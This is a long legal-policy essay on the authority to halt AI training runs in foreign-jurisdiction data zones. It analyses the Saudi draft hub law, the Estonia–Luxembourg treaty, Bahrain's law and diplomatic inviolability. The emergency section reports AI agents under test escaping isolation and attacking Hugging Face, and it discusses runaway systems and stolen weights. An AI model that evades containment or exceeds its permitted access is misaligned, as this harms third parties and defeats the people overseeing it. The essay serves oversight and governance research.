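# Who can halt an AI training run in a data zone under foreign law

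## What a foreign-jurisdiction data zone is, and what a halt would have to stop

A foreign-jurisdiction data zone, more commonly called a "data embassy", is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that stands in one state (the host state) but operates under the law of another (the guest state). The first such zones held backup copies of government records, and there was little reason to ask who could shut one down quickly. Several governments now want to offer zones to companies that sell cloud computing and build AI. If one of those companies were training a frontier model (one at the limit of current capability) in a zone and the model proved dangerous, the guest state would have legal authority, the host state would control the power supply and the police, and the company would be running the machines.

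### From stored records to computing for AI

Estonia's data zone in Luxembourg is the basic model. In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonia's banks, newspapers and government websites, and after years of preparation it signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text. Luxembourg supplies a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment and data in it. Under a rule called inviolability, Luxembourg's officials can't enter or search the space unless Estonia agrees or an emergency arises. If Estonia lost its own data centres, it could rebuild its registers from the copies in Luxembourg.

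The word "embassy" is misleading here. According to the bill's explanatory note, the centre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, does not apply to it. Even if it did, the room would not be Estonian territory, because the host state's law applies inside real embassies too, subject to privileges such as the bar on searches, as Yeong explains in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*. A zone under foreign law is therefore still host territory, where the host has promised not to use some of its powers. The extent of that promise depends on the text of each law or treaty.

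Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021. A 2018 Bahraini law, intended to attract cloud companies, lets designated data centres hold customers' content under foreign law. Yeong calls the Estonian type the security model and the Bahraini type the developmental model, and thinks they share little beyond the name. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, describes the shift from the first model to the second more critically, as turning a threatened state's defence into a commodity.

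The machines' work has also changed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) orders the possible uses in four tiers: keeping backups, running state systems from abroad, delivering public services from abroad, and getting access to computing power or AI that a state cannot build at home. Only the first is well established. The institute warns that a host's legal guarantees may not be enough for the fourth, because the guest also depends on the companies that supply the technology.

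Saudi Arabia has the most developed plan for zones on this larger scale. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025; according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, the draft had not become law by May 2026. It uses the word "hub" for a whole data centre or a physically isolated part of one, and Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) sets out three kinds:

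- In a private hub, a guest state hosts its own data and systems for its sole use, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company hosts systems for itself or its subscribers under the law of a guest state that has such a treaty.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider serves customers whose content falls under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved, with or without a treaty.

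The draft is a law about hosting. Another CMS commentary, *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), found the term "AI" only in the draft's title. Yet CST's announcement names major AI and cloud companies as the intended users of extended and virtual hubs. Anyone applying the law to a training run there would have to use rules written for stored data and online services.

A zone involves two private parties as well as the two states. The operator runs the zone's machines, and the AI developer uses them to train a model or serve one to customers. One company may do both. If the developer instead rents from the operator, the developer's staff can end the job and the operator's staff can switch off the hardware. Neither group needs many people on site, since much of this work can be done over a network from another country.

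### Training runs, deployed models and checkpoints

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Many chips work together to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and they exchange results at every step. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a fairly small example, in which several Korean organisations trained a model of 102 billion parameters on a cluster of 504 chips. One slow machine could delay the entire job. Interruptions are common. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours.

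Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that frontier training runs have also grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and sees economic reasons for their length to level off at around nine months. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before the final run: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. An order to stop "the training run" would therefore have to specify which of the computations in the building it covers.

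Because failures are so frequent, developers save checkpoints. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on how to make them smaller, defines checkpointing as the periodic storing of model states for recovery. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the unfinished model from which the run can resume, in the same building or elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its size at about 840 gigabytes for a model of 70 billion parameters. The sum is simple: for each parameter the file holds the weight and two further numbers that the training algorithm needs, at four bytes each, and

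70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 840 gigabytes.

That fits on one ordinary hard disk and would take about eleven minutes to send out of the building over a link of ten gigabits a second. Frontier models are larger and their checkpoints grow in proportion, but the files are still tiny compared with the installation that produces them. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes training that may save a checkpoint at every step, so the files can also be very recent.

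Deployment means running a finished model, either for outside users or within the company. Engineers call this inference. It needs only the weights, which make up a third of the file just described, and far fewer chips than training. A company can run many copies at the same time in different data centres.

Stopping a run, stopping a model in use and preventing a restart are therefore separate tasks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes a related distinction between restricting training, inference and post-training, the further training that a finished model receives. It notes that measures aimed at training become much less relevant once a dangerous model exists.

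A training run is the easiest of the three to find. It is one job, usually in one place, and its machines wait for one another. A deployed model may have copies outside the zone, so anyone who wants to stop it must locate each copy and reckon with the users who lose the service. Preventing a restart requires accounting for every copy of the checkpoint and the hardware that could load it. Even inside a single cluster, preventing a restart takes a deliberate step. Lablup's system restarted failed jobs automatically, typically at intervals of about eleven minutes, and kept three spare machines to replace faulty ones. Such software might well treat an official's intervention at one rack as another hardware fault.

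The tasks also overlap. A checkpoint from late in a run is close to a finished model, so stopping the run but leaving the checkpoint in place prevents little more than the last few weeks of training.

### What could count as an emergency

The term "AI emergency" has no agreed definition, but most of what people mean by it falls into three kinds of event, which require different kinds of halt.

The first is loss of control, in which a model pursues goals that nobody gave it or escapes the limits its developer set. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents (copies of a model that can use software tools) from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a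 company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents only four days later.

A model can also do exactly what an attacker asks. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a malicious actor using AI to carry out a large cyberattack. Training may have ended long before, and the urgent need is to halt the deployed copy that the attacker is using. The attacker may be a paying customer in a third country, which neither the host nor the guest state governs.

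If the weights are stolen, shutting down the zone does not affect the thief's copy, which runs on the thief's own machines. A quick halt while the files are being copied can at best keep the rest from leaving, and for that, cutting the network matters more than stopping the chips. Barnett and colleagues write that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once they are in malicious hands.

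They take a similar view of runaway systems. They think shutting one down is technically fairly straightforward while it remains inside data centres, but doubt that anyone could do so after it has spread to personal computers. A halt inside a zone is therefore most useful in the early hours, when there is likely to be the least evidence that it is needed.

### The parts of "authority to halt"

Perez divides the question of who has the authority to halt a model into four: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. This division suits a system under one government, where the state that may order a halt can usually also send someone to carry it out. In a data zone, those two powers may belong to different states, so "who may stop it" has to be split into who may order a halt and who can carry it out. The two questions about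 evidence can be treated as one, which again leaves four questions.

The **right to order** is the legal power to issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop a training run or a deployed model. The guest state may claim this power because its law applies in the zone, and the host state may have reserved some of it. The company's management has this power over its staff.

**The right to enter and enforce.** A state's right to physically enforce its orders, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at its border. A regulator in the guest state may therefore issue an order that binds the company but have no police who can go to the building. Conversely, the Estonian agreement lets Luxembourg, the host state, presume consent to enter in a fire or comparable emergency, but that clause gives it no power to tell Estonia which systems to run.

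The **physical means** of halting a run include the circuit breaker, the cable, the chips and the administrator's password. Perez stresses that a model acts only through the ordinary software around it, and that revoking a credential or cutting a connection will stop that software whatever the model produces. The password and the breaker may be in different countries. Whoever holds either one can use it, whether or not they have the legal right to, and a person who has that right may hold neither.

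**Someone has to know that a halt is needed and that it has worked.** The developer's engineers can see what the model is doing. A host state can measure electricity and traffic at the edge of the site, but it can learn little from them about whether the computation is dangerous. A guest state may know only what the company reports. Confirming a halt is harder still, because even if the machines are off, a checkpoint may already have left the site. Hugging Face used its own defenses in July, but it could not have told anyone which machines to switch off.

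Perez offers some evidence that one of these parts can be missing while others are present. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm for the study, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and for systems acting on their own. Few of these incidents resemble a training run in a guarded building, so the proportions do not apply to data zones.

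### An invented case

The following case is invented, but its scale is plausible. Computer Weekly reported a Saudi plan to install several hundred thousand Nvidia AI chips over five years, starting with a shipment of 18,000. The full installation would draw 500 megawatts.

A company from state G is training a frontier model in state H. Its 500-megawatt cluster stands in an extended hub, where a treaty between G and H applies G's law to the company's services. Some of the staff who run the machines work on site, and the others work remotely from G. The hub's electricity comes from H's grid, and its cables to G and everywhere else also come from H.

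## The hosting laws and agreements: what host and guest state may do

In the invented case, whether state H may cut the cluster's electricity or state G may order the company to stop depends first on the law or treaty that created the zone. The main examples come from Saudi Arabia, Luxembourg and Bahrain. These instruments were meant to assure foreign customers that the machines would keep running and that nobody would interfere with the data. A government that wanted to halt a training run would have to look for the power in clauses written to deal with fires, court evidence and diplomatic disputes.

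### Status of the Saudi draft

The consultation on the Saudi draft closed on 14 May 2025, and the text still appears to be a draft in December 2026. Nighat still called it a draft on 27 August, about three months after CMS's guide. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey of new Saudi rules, lists a Responsible AI Policy, a national AI risk framework and several other measures among its key takeaways, but not the hub law. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the Official Gazette. Even if the government had published it on 1 December, it would not take effect before the end of January 2027.

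No hub can therefore operate under this law yet. A foreign company that trains a model in a Saudi data centre today is subject to ordinary Saudi law, unless a separate treaty provides otherwise. The draft's wording may change before enactment. Law firms' summaries of the draft agree on its outline but differ on several points relevant to halting a training run.

Under the draft, the Council of Ministers would name a "Competent Authority" to approve operators, monitor compliance and keep a register of hubs. CMS mentions CST and the Saudi data and AI authority as candidates. Until the council decides, a foreign regulator with an urgent worry about a hub would not know whom to call. The register would help only a little. *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025) says it would list the hubs, the foreign states behind them and the agreements, so an official could not use it to find out which building is training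 a frontier model.

### Private hubs: emergency entry and the promise of supply

Articles 3 and 4 of the Saudi draft cover private hubs, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The guest country runs such a hub itself and bears full responsibility for it. It needs no special power to halt a training run, since its own officials or contractors can switch the machines off. The case is more difficult when the host wants to halt a run and the guest will not.

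Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law would give the guest state broad protections against the host. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft's promise of "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". The treaty between the two states would set the extent of these protections.

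Commentators describe the exception for emergencies differently. O'Connell writes that Saudi authorities may enter a private hub only to address critical threats such as fire or national emergencies. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, lists fires, floods and cybersecurity threats, and adds that the government may "intervene directly in Hub operations" in a natural disaster or a threat to public safety. Al Tamimi & Company write only that local authorities may intervene during emergencies.

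Which version is correct could determine whether officials may enter during an AI emergency. Agents that break into other companies' systems, or thieves who are copying a model's weights, are clearly a cybersecurity threat, so under Singh's version officials could enter. Under O'Connell's version, the Saudi government would have to treat the event as a national emergency, which would be harder to justify if all the victims were abroad. If OpenAI's agents had been running in a Saudi hub when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Saudi Arabia itself might not have been harmed. None of the summaries specifies who decides that an emergency exists, whether the host must warn the guest, or how long officials may stay.

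Entering a building is also different from controlling what happens in it. Firefighters who come in under an emergency clause may have to cut the power, which would stop a training run as a side effect. It is a stronger claim that officials may enter a building that is in no danger and stop a computation because of what it is computing. A right of entry alone probably would not allow that, though Singh's "intervene directly" would.

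The host could avoid the question of entry by cutting the electricity at a substation outside the site. But under the draft, the host would also promise supply. Al Tamimi & Company list protection and "necessary resources" among what Saudi Arabia would provide to a private hub, and O'Connell writes that the kingdom would pledge, through the bilateral agreements, to safeguard connectivity and resources. A deliberate power cut would break that pledge unless an exception applied. If the pledge is in each treaty, host and guest can negotiate an exception for dangerous computing at the start. If it is in the law itself, every private hub receives it automatically, and the exception has to come from some other clause.

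Saudi officials would have such a clause to cite. Pinsent Masons reports that nothing in the law is to prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. The clause is very wide, and a Saudi lawyer would cite it first in a real emergency. However, it only guides judges in interpreting the other clauses. It appoints no official to act, sets out no procedure, and cannot cancel Saudi Arabia's treaty commitments to other states.

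Al Tamimi & Company also say that a private hub's operations must follow international law and must not compromise Saudi infrastructure or digital goals. A 500-megawatt cluster that destabilised the grid would presumably breach this condition. But the firm describes no power to suspend a hub for such a breach, so the host might have to choose between complaining and ending the whole arrangement.

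### Extended hubs: the company in the middle

The cluster in the invented case stands in an extended hub. The commentaries agree least about this type of hub and differ even on its purpose. O'Connell describes a centre where a hired operator hosts a guest country's data, and Singh also has in mind a guest that cannot run its own infrastructure. CMS says the hub hosts the operator's own data and services, and Clyde & Co adds those of the operator's subscribers. CST's announcement supports this wider reading, because it describes the intended users as AI and cloud companies. If the narrower reading were right, a private company's training run would not belong in an extended hub.

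Articles 5 and 6 require two agreements, one between Saudi Arabia and the guest country and another with the operator. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the provisions for private hubs also apply here unless the parties agree otherwise. On that basis, the emergency clause and the promise of supply both carry over. CMS found the wording on privileges unclear. Singh calls the protection limited and says its content depends on the treaty and on protocols from the Competent Authority. Weak privileges help a host that wants to stop a run, because it can then use more of its ordinary police powers inside the building.

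The guest country must guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international practice on data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services. To keep that guarantee, it needs some power over the operator under its own law. But the guarantee does not cover the safety of the models in the hub, and no summary describes a right for the guest country's inspectors or police to enter. They would need Saudi consent, given either in the treaty or at the time of entry.

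The host could also act through the operator's own agreement. The Competent Authority could make approval conditional on a duty to stop designated machines on request, and the operator would then owe that duty whatever the guest state's law provided. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the draft requires such a condition.

According to Al Tamimi & Company, an operator remains subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless specifically exempted. Suppose the company in the invented case had put its on-site engineers in an office across the road from the hub. The hub's protections would not cover that office, so H's police could enter it under H's ordinary law and, if that law allowed such an order, tell the engineers to end the job.

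### Virtual hubs: foreign content on Saudi machines

In a virtual hub, foreign law applies to the customers' content, which Pinsent Masons list as software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that customers or their users store, transmit or process. This list covers model weights, checkpoints and training code, but not the chips or the power supply.

The courts and authorities of the designated foreign state would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content. One could argue that this bars Saudi Arabia from stopping a run, because an order to switch off the machines also determines what happens to the customer's content. The opposing argument is that a halt leaves the files where they are, without anyone reading, seizing or altering them.

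The draft partly settles the dispute in the host's favour. Saudi Arabia keeps the right to "take action" under Saudi or international law when it "reasonably considers" that hosting or processing the content could constitute "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". This is the widest power of intervention that any commentator quotes from the draft. Training and running a model both count as processing, and the harm need only be possible. Because the clause also protects other states, it could cover an attack from a Saudi data centre on a company in Europe, even if the attack would not count as a national emergency in Saudi Arabia.

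The clause's term "harmful act" suits a cyberattack in progress better than a training run that might produce a dangerous model in two months. "Take action" names no particular measure, and the reference to Saudi or international law suggests that officials would have to find the specific power elsewhere. They might instead ban the provider, which Singh mentions as a possibility where its operations could disrupt public order or national stability. But the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes virtual hubs as shared environments, so a ban could also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the run.

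Which foreign state has jurisdiction depends on the customer. According to Pinsent Masons, a provider may designate only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If a developer from G rented the machines through a subsidiary in a third state, that state's courts might have exclusive jurisdiction over the model, and G's regulator might have none under the Saudi law.

### Whether Saudi authorities would enforce a foreign halt order

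The draft does offer foreign states some help in virtual hubs. According to O'Connell, the designated state's courts and authorities may issue binding orders for the production, disclosure or preservation of customer content, and Saudi authorities would cooperate in enforcing "final and executable" orders from the foreign courts. Suppose a court in G learns that a model in training has started to attack outside systems. It issues an interim order requiring the developer and the Saudi provider to stop the run until a full hearing.

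The order covers only producing, disclosing or preserving content. To produce content is to hand it over, to disclose it is to reveal it, and to preserve it is to keep it from being lost or changed. None of these means to stop computing. A lawyer for G could argue that preservation requires a halt, because a training run keeps changing the model. But the provider could comply by copying the latest checkpoint and letting the run continue.

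The interim order is not final either, because courts issue such orders before deciding the case and can change or withdraw them. It may well be executable, since many legal systems let interim orders take effect at once, but the draft, as O'Connell summarises it, requires an order to be both final and executable. "Final" could conceivably mean only "formally issued and in force". The interim order would then count as final, but its subject would still disqualify it.

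O'Connell describes orders from both courts and public authorities, but mentions Saudi cooperation only for court orders. If the draft's wording matches this description, an AI regulator in G would also need a court order to get Saudi cooperation.

Other summaries describe broader powers for the foreign state. CMS describes binding orders "concerning Customer Data", without listing permitted subjects, and Saudi cooperation in enforcing them. Singh also reports that Saudi Arabia would cooperate with the foreign authorities on enforcement, and Al Tamimi & Company refers to those authorities' powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over the content. On these accounts, G could well have the right to order a halt and some claim to Saudi help in carrying it out.

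However, O'Connell's account is the most specific about which orders qualify, and if it follows the draft's wording, an urgent order to stop computing probably falls outside the promised cooperation. Saudi Arabia could still choose to help. G's most promising route would be to send its court's findings to the Saudi authorities as evidence, so that they could "reasonably consider" the processing harmful and act under their own reserved right. Saudi Arabia would still decide whether and when to act.

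G can also take the simpler option of ordering the developer to halt the run, since the developer is within its reach and its engineers can end the job over the network. G needs Saudi help when the developer refuses, when it has lost control of the system, or when only the provider's staff can act. Orders about content remain useful alongside a halt. With a production order, G's experts could obtain a checkpoint and test whether the model is as dangerous as people fear. A preservation order could be counterproductive, because it would forbid anyone to delete the checkpoint from which the run could restart.

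All this concerns virtual hubs. For private and extended hubs, the treaty would have to state whether the host enforces the guest's orders.

### Termination and the 120 days

Under Article 9, the Council of Ministers or its delegate may end any agreement or cancel any approval "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty" (quoted by Reed Smith). It may also do so when Saudi Arabia no longer has diplomatic relations with a guest country. The grounds are broad enough to cover a dangerous model, and delegation could speed up the decision.

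If the agreement is terminated, the hub keeps its privileges for a transition period, but commentators disagree about how long that period lasts. Pinsent Masons write that the law's provisions continue to apply for 120 days after any termination, or longer if the notice allows. Al Tamimi & Company write that the 120 days apply only to virtual hubs, and that private and extended hubs keep their privileges for the period set in the treaty. Reed Smith also distinguish by type of hub, giving the transition as "an agreed period or up to 120 days".

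Al Tamimi & Company's version is most likely correct. It follows the draft article by article, and Reed Smith's summary agrees with it. It also fits the design of the law, which has to set the number of days itself because a virtual hub may have no treaty behind it. It is harder to tell whether the period is "up to 120 days" or "120 days or longer". If 120 days is the maximum, the government could perhaps give a virtual hub only a few days' notice, but if it is the minimum, the hub keeps its legal protections for about four months.

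Four months is long compared with a training run. A run planned for nine months, the length at which Epoch AI expects frontier runs to level off, could be five months old when the notice arrived and still finish in time. Pinsent Masons explain that the period is meant to let customers move their data and services to other hosts, and a checkpoint is among the easiest things to move. Termination could put commercial pressure on a company, but it is close to useless for stopping a run and preventing its restart. A government in a hurry would have to rely on its emergency powers during the transition.

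### Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia and Monaco

The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg is in force, has a published English text, and involves no private AI developer. Estonia owns the equipment, so it can stop its own systems at any time. According to OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017), the location of the servers is secret and only people the Estonian state has cleared have access to them.

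The agreement, as reproduced in ComplexDiscovery (2022), obliges Luxembourg to provide premises "in full working condition" for hosting Estonian data and systems. A room without electricity would hardly meet that description, so Luxembourg would need to justify deliberately cutting the power.

The agreement defines "force majeure", the usual legal excuse for failing to perform, as "any unforeseeable situation or event beyond the control of the Parties". The event must prevent the parties from fulfilling their obligations and must not result from their error or negligence. A flood would qualify, and so might an attack like the drone strikes that hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026. A decision to cut the power because a model has become dangerous fits the definition badly, since Luxembourg could still supply the electricity and would be choosing not to. If the danger arose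 from a mistake by Estonia's engineers, the condition about error would be a further obstacle.

The remaining option is the emergency clause, which lets Luxembourg presume Estonia's consent to enter in a fire or comparable emergency. A lawyer could try to argue that a runaway computation is comparable. The reference to fire suggests that the clause covers physical danger that spreads while people wait for permission. An AI system attacking outside networks would be similarly urgent, but it would not pose a similar threat to the building or the people near it.

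The agreement improves on the Saudi draft in one respect by naming the responsible bodies, Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and Luxembourg's state IT centre, so each side knows whom to contact in an emergency. Estonia can consent to entry or shut the system down itself, either of which would be much faster than formally changing the treaty. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), the consolidated parliamentary file, shows that the two states signed on 20 June 2017, that the bill reached parliament on 13 September, and that the chamber first voted for it on 14 November, 147 days after the signing. States that want a halting clause therefore need to agree on it well before an emergency.

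The World Economic Forum says Monaco's 2021 agreement is similar to Estonia's, but does not describe its terms on entry, electricity or termination, so those terms may differ from Estonia's.

### Bahrain's 2018 law

Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, on cloud computing services for foreign parties, lets foreign states apply their own law to designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval. Data in Bahraini cloud centres can therefore remain under Swiss law, for example. Nighat describes Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law.

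The World Economic Forum compares the two models from a customer's point of view. A treaty gives strong inviolability and protections like those of diplomats, while a host's own statute is quicker to enact. Someone who wants a run stopped would prefer the statute. The Forum mentions no inviolable premises in Bahrain, and a law that changes the rules for content does not by itself remove the host's ordinary authority over buildings, electricity and local companies. Bahrain could also amend its statute without any foreign state's consent, unless it had separately promised not to.

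A foreign state gains less from this model. It can apply its law to its customers' content, much as in a Saudi virtual hub, but the Forum describes no guarantee that Bahraini police would enforce an order to stop computing. The state would have to rely on the company to comply or on Bahrain to help voluntarily.

### The powers compared

"None reported" in the table means that the commentaries discussed above mention no such rule. The instrument itself may contain one.

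| Instrument | Host state may | Host's promise of supply | Guest state may | Rule on stopping computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi draft, private hub | Enter in emergencies; terminate, with privileges probably lasting for the period in the treaty | Protection, connectivity and resources | Run the hub under its own law and switch it off | None reported |
| Saudi draft, extended hub | Probably the same as for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | Probably the same as for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | Apply its law to the operator's services; no right of entry reported | None reported |
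| Saudi draft, virtual hub | "Take action" against possible harm to itself or another state; terminate, with a 120-day transition | None reported | Issue orders on content, with Saudi help in enforcing them (in O'Connell's account, only "final and executable" court orders) | None reported |
| Estonia–Luxembourg, 2017 | Presume consent to enter in a fire or comparable emergency | Premises "in full working condition" | Control its equipment and data, and decide who has access | None in the emergency clause |
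| Monaco–Luxembourg, 2021 | None reported | None reported | Host its data under a treaty similar to Estonia's | None reported |
| Bahrain, 2018 | Approve foreign jurisdictions case by case; use its ordinary powers over buildings and companies, as far as the law leaves them intact | None reported | Apply its law to designated cloud environments | None reported |

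## International law: protected premises and the plea of emergency

No hosting law or agreement has a reported rule on stopping a computation. Where they have no rule, general international law applies, which consists of custom and conventions that nearly every state has joined. That law starts from territory, so the host state may act on its own soil unless it has promised otherwise, while the guest state needs permission to act there.

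### The guest state on the host's soil

Under the basic rule, a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it, but it has wide freedom to apply its laws, in its own courts, to people, property and acts abroad. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), set out this rule in its 1927 Lotus judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus had hit a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, France protested that Turkey had no jurisdiction, and the court decided for Turkey.

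This is the source of the limit on enforcement jurisdiction. In the invented case, G's courts may punish managers in G who refuse an order to stop the cluster, but G's officers may not switch off the machines in H unless H agrees. In the treaty behind the extended hub, H consents to the application of G's law, but not obviously to enforcement by G's police. The court also held that restrictions on a state's independence may not be presumed, which favours reading the treaty narrowly.

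It is less clear whether an officer in G may log in to the cluster and end the job. The phrase "in any form" seems to cover this, since the command takes effect on machines in H. But the officer never leaves G, and the company could lawfully have sent the same command. G can avoid the argument by ordering the company's engineers in G to send the command, because it then uses its power only on people in its own territory.

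A third state whose companies were attacked from the hub would be in a similar position. The court found no rule that stopped Turkey from taking account of effects on a Turkish ship, so the victim state could probably prosecute the people responsible, but it could not send police to H either.

### Embassies and consulates

Embassies have the strictest form of inviolability. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's agents may not enter a mission's premises without the consent of its head, and may not search or requisition the property inside. The drafters deliberately left an exception for fire out of the text (Centre for International Law, *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, 1961). Delegates at the 1961 conference rejected amendments that would have allowed essential measures to protect life and property in a public emergency, according to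 *Inviolability and the Protest at the Bahraini Embassy*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. United Nations records of the debate show one delegate opposing Irish-Japanese and Mexican amendments as dangerous exceptions that the drafting commission had already rejected.

Denza writes in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a note for the UN's legal library, that officials may not enter diplomatic premises without consent, even in an emergency or in response to abuse. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman. Britain broke off relations with Libya, and everyone in the mission left the country under immunity. A declaration published by the Organization of American States (OAS) cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for the same strict view.

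The 1961 conference also debated radio transmitters, which only technologically advanced states then operated in their embassies. Other states worried about propaganda broadcasts from buildings they could not enter. One amendment would have required "proper arrangements" for using a transmitter under local law. Denza explains that delegates dropped those words because they might have implied a right of inspection, but kept the rule that a mission needs the host's consent to install a transmitter. A state that grants a data zone full inviolability would be in much the same position, and its best chance to set conditions would be before the machines arrive.

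Consulates have weaker protection. Article 31 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, as reproduced by Refworld, protects only the part of the building that staff use exclusively for consular work. The host state's officials may assume consent to enter "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action". The emergency clause in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg resembles this rule.

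The scope of "other disaster" is as debatable as the wording of Estonia's clause, but the idea of assumed consent favours a narrow reading. Almost any consul would want firefighters to put out a fire, but a host state would find it much harder to assume that a guest state wants its training run stopped, especially if the guest has just refused by telephone.

### Whether a commercial data centre qualifies

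A commercial data centre almost certainly has neither diplomatic nor consular protection unless a treaty grants it. The diplomatic convention covers buildings used for the purposes of a mission, which include representing a state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, and developing economic and scientific relations. This list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a government's own computing centre. The argument would be much less plausible for a centre training a company's model for sale. A guest state also needs the host state's express consent to open mission offices outside the place where the mission is established. The consular definition is narrower because it requires exclusive use for the consular post.

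Judges have disagreed about how a building becomes mission premises. In a dispute over 42 avenue Foch in Paris, the ICJ's majority decided in 2020 that the building had not acquired that status, since France had objected. A dissenting judge thought that inviolability should apply once a state actually uses a building for its mission (ICJ, 2020). The cluster in the invented case would not qualify as mission premises on either view, because H could object to a claim of diplomatic status and the cluster is used commercially.

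Three partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, also call it risky for data embassies in general to rely on the two Vienna conventions alone. They recommend a binding treaty that makes the premises inviolable and treats the data as the guest state's archives. The treaty must also take effect in the host's domestic law before any data moves. Nighat points out that no standard model exists, so each pair of states has to negotiate its own terms.

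Without such a treaty, H's police could enter the cluster under H's ordinary law, and G could not complain that they had violated protected premises. With one, whether H's police could enter would depend largely on whether the drafters had copied Article 31, which has a fire exception, or Article 22, which lacks even that. The Baker Botts lawyers also expect hosts to want a ban on uses incompatible with the facility's purpose or with other rules of international law. H could cite a breach of that ban if it had to defend a halt.

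### Countermeasures and the Tehran judgment

If a treaty does protect the cluster and H's police break in anyway to stop the run, H will need a defence. The usual source is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. The simplest defence is that G consented to the entry, in which case H did nothing wrong.

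Without consent, H might call the entry a countermeasure, meaning a breach that a state commits to make another state end or repair an earlier breach. The earlier breach must be G's, so a company's dangerous training run does not automatically count, though it might if G had guaranteed the company's conduct and failed to control it. H must first call on G to comply. It must normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, but it may skip both when it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. If H is wrong about G's breach, H is responsible for the unlawful entry.

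Article 50 adds that a state taking countermeasures must still respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular premises, archives and documents. Read literally, this rule does not cover a data zone, which is neither an embassy nor a consulate. The rule's purpose supports that reading. According to the International Law Commission, the rule keeps channels of communication open between states in dispute and prevents diplomats from becoming "resident hostages", and a server hall full of commercial chips serves neither purpose.

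G could reply that a treaty giving the zone an embassy's inviolability was also meant to give it an embassy's protection from countermeasures. The commission accepts that states may agree to exclude countermeasures, but a court would probably want clearer evidence of such an agreement than the word "inviolable".

The bar on countermeasures rests partly on the Tehran hostages case. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy, and Iran's government endorsed the occupation, accusing the Americans of espionage and decades of interference. The ICJ (1980) held that even proven abuses would not have justified Iran's conduct, because diplomatic law is a "self-contained régime" with its own remedies. A host state can declare a diplomat unwelcome without giving reasons, or break off relations and close the mission. The court considered these remedies fully effective because a diplomat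 who is about to lose immunity will leave.

Expelling staff or breaking off relations would be much less effective against a training run. H could expel every engineer in the hub and the cluster would keep computing, perhaps with colleagues abroad supervising it. Even after a break in relations, a host must respect and protect an embassy's premises. The court's reason for excluding other defences is therefore weak in a data zone, where the hosting treaty may provide no remedy faster than termination. A guest state could still argue that a treaty allowing entry for fire and similar emergencies has already settled which emergencies count.

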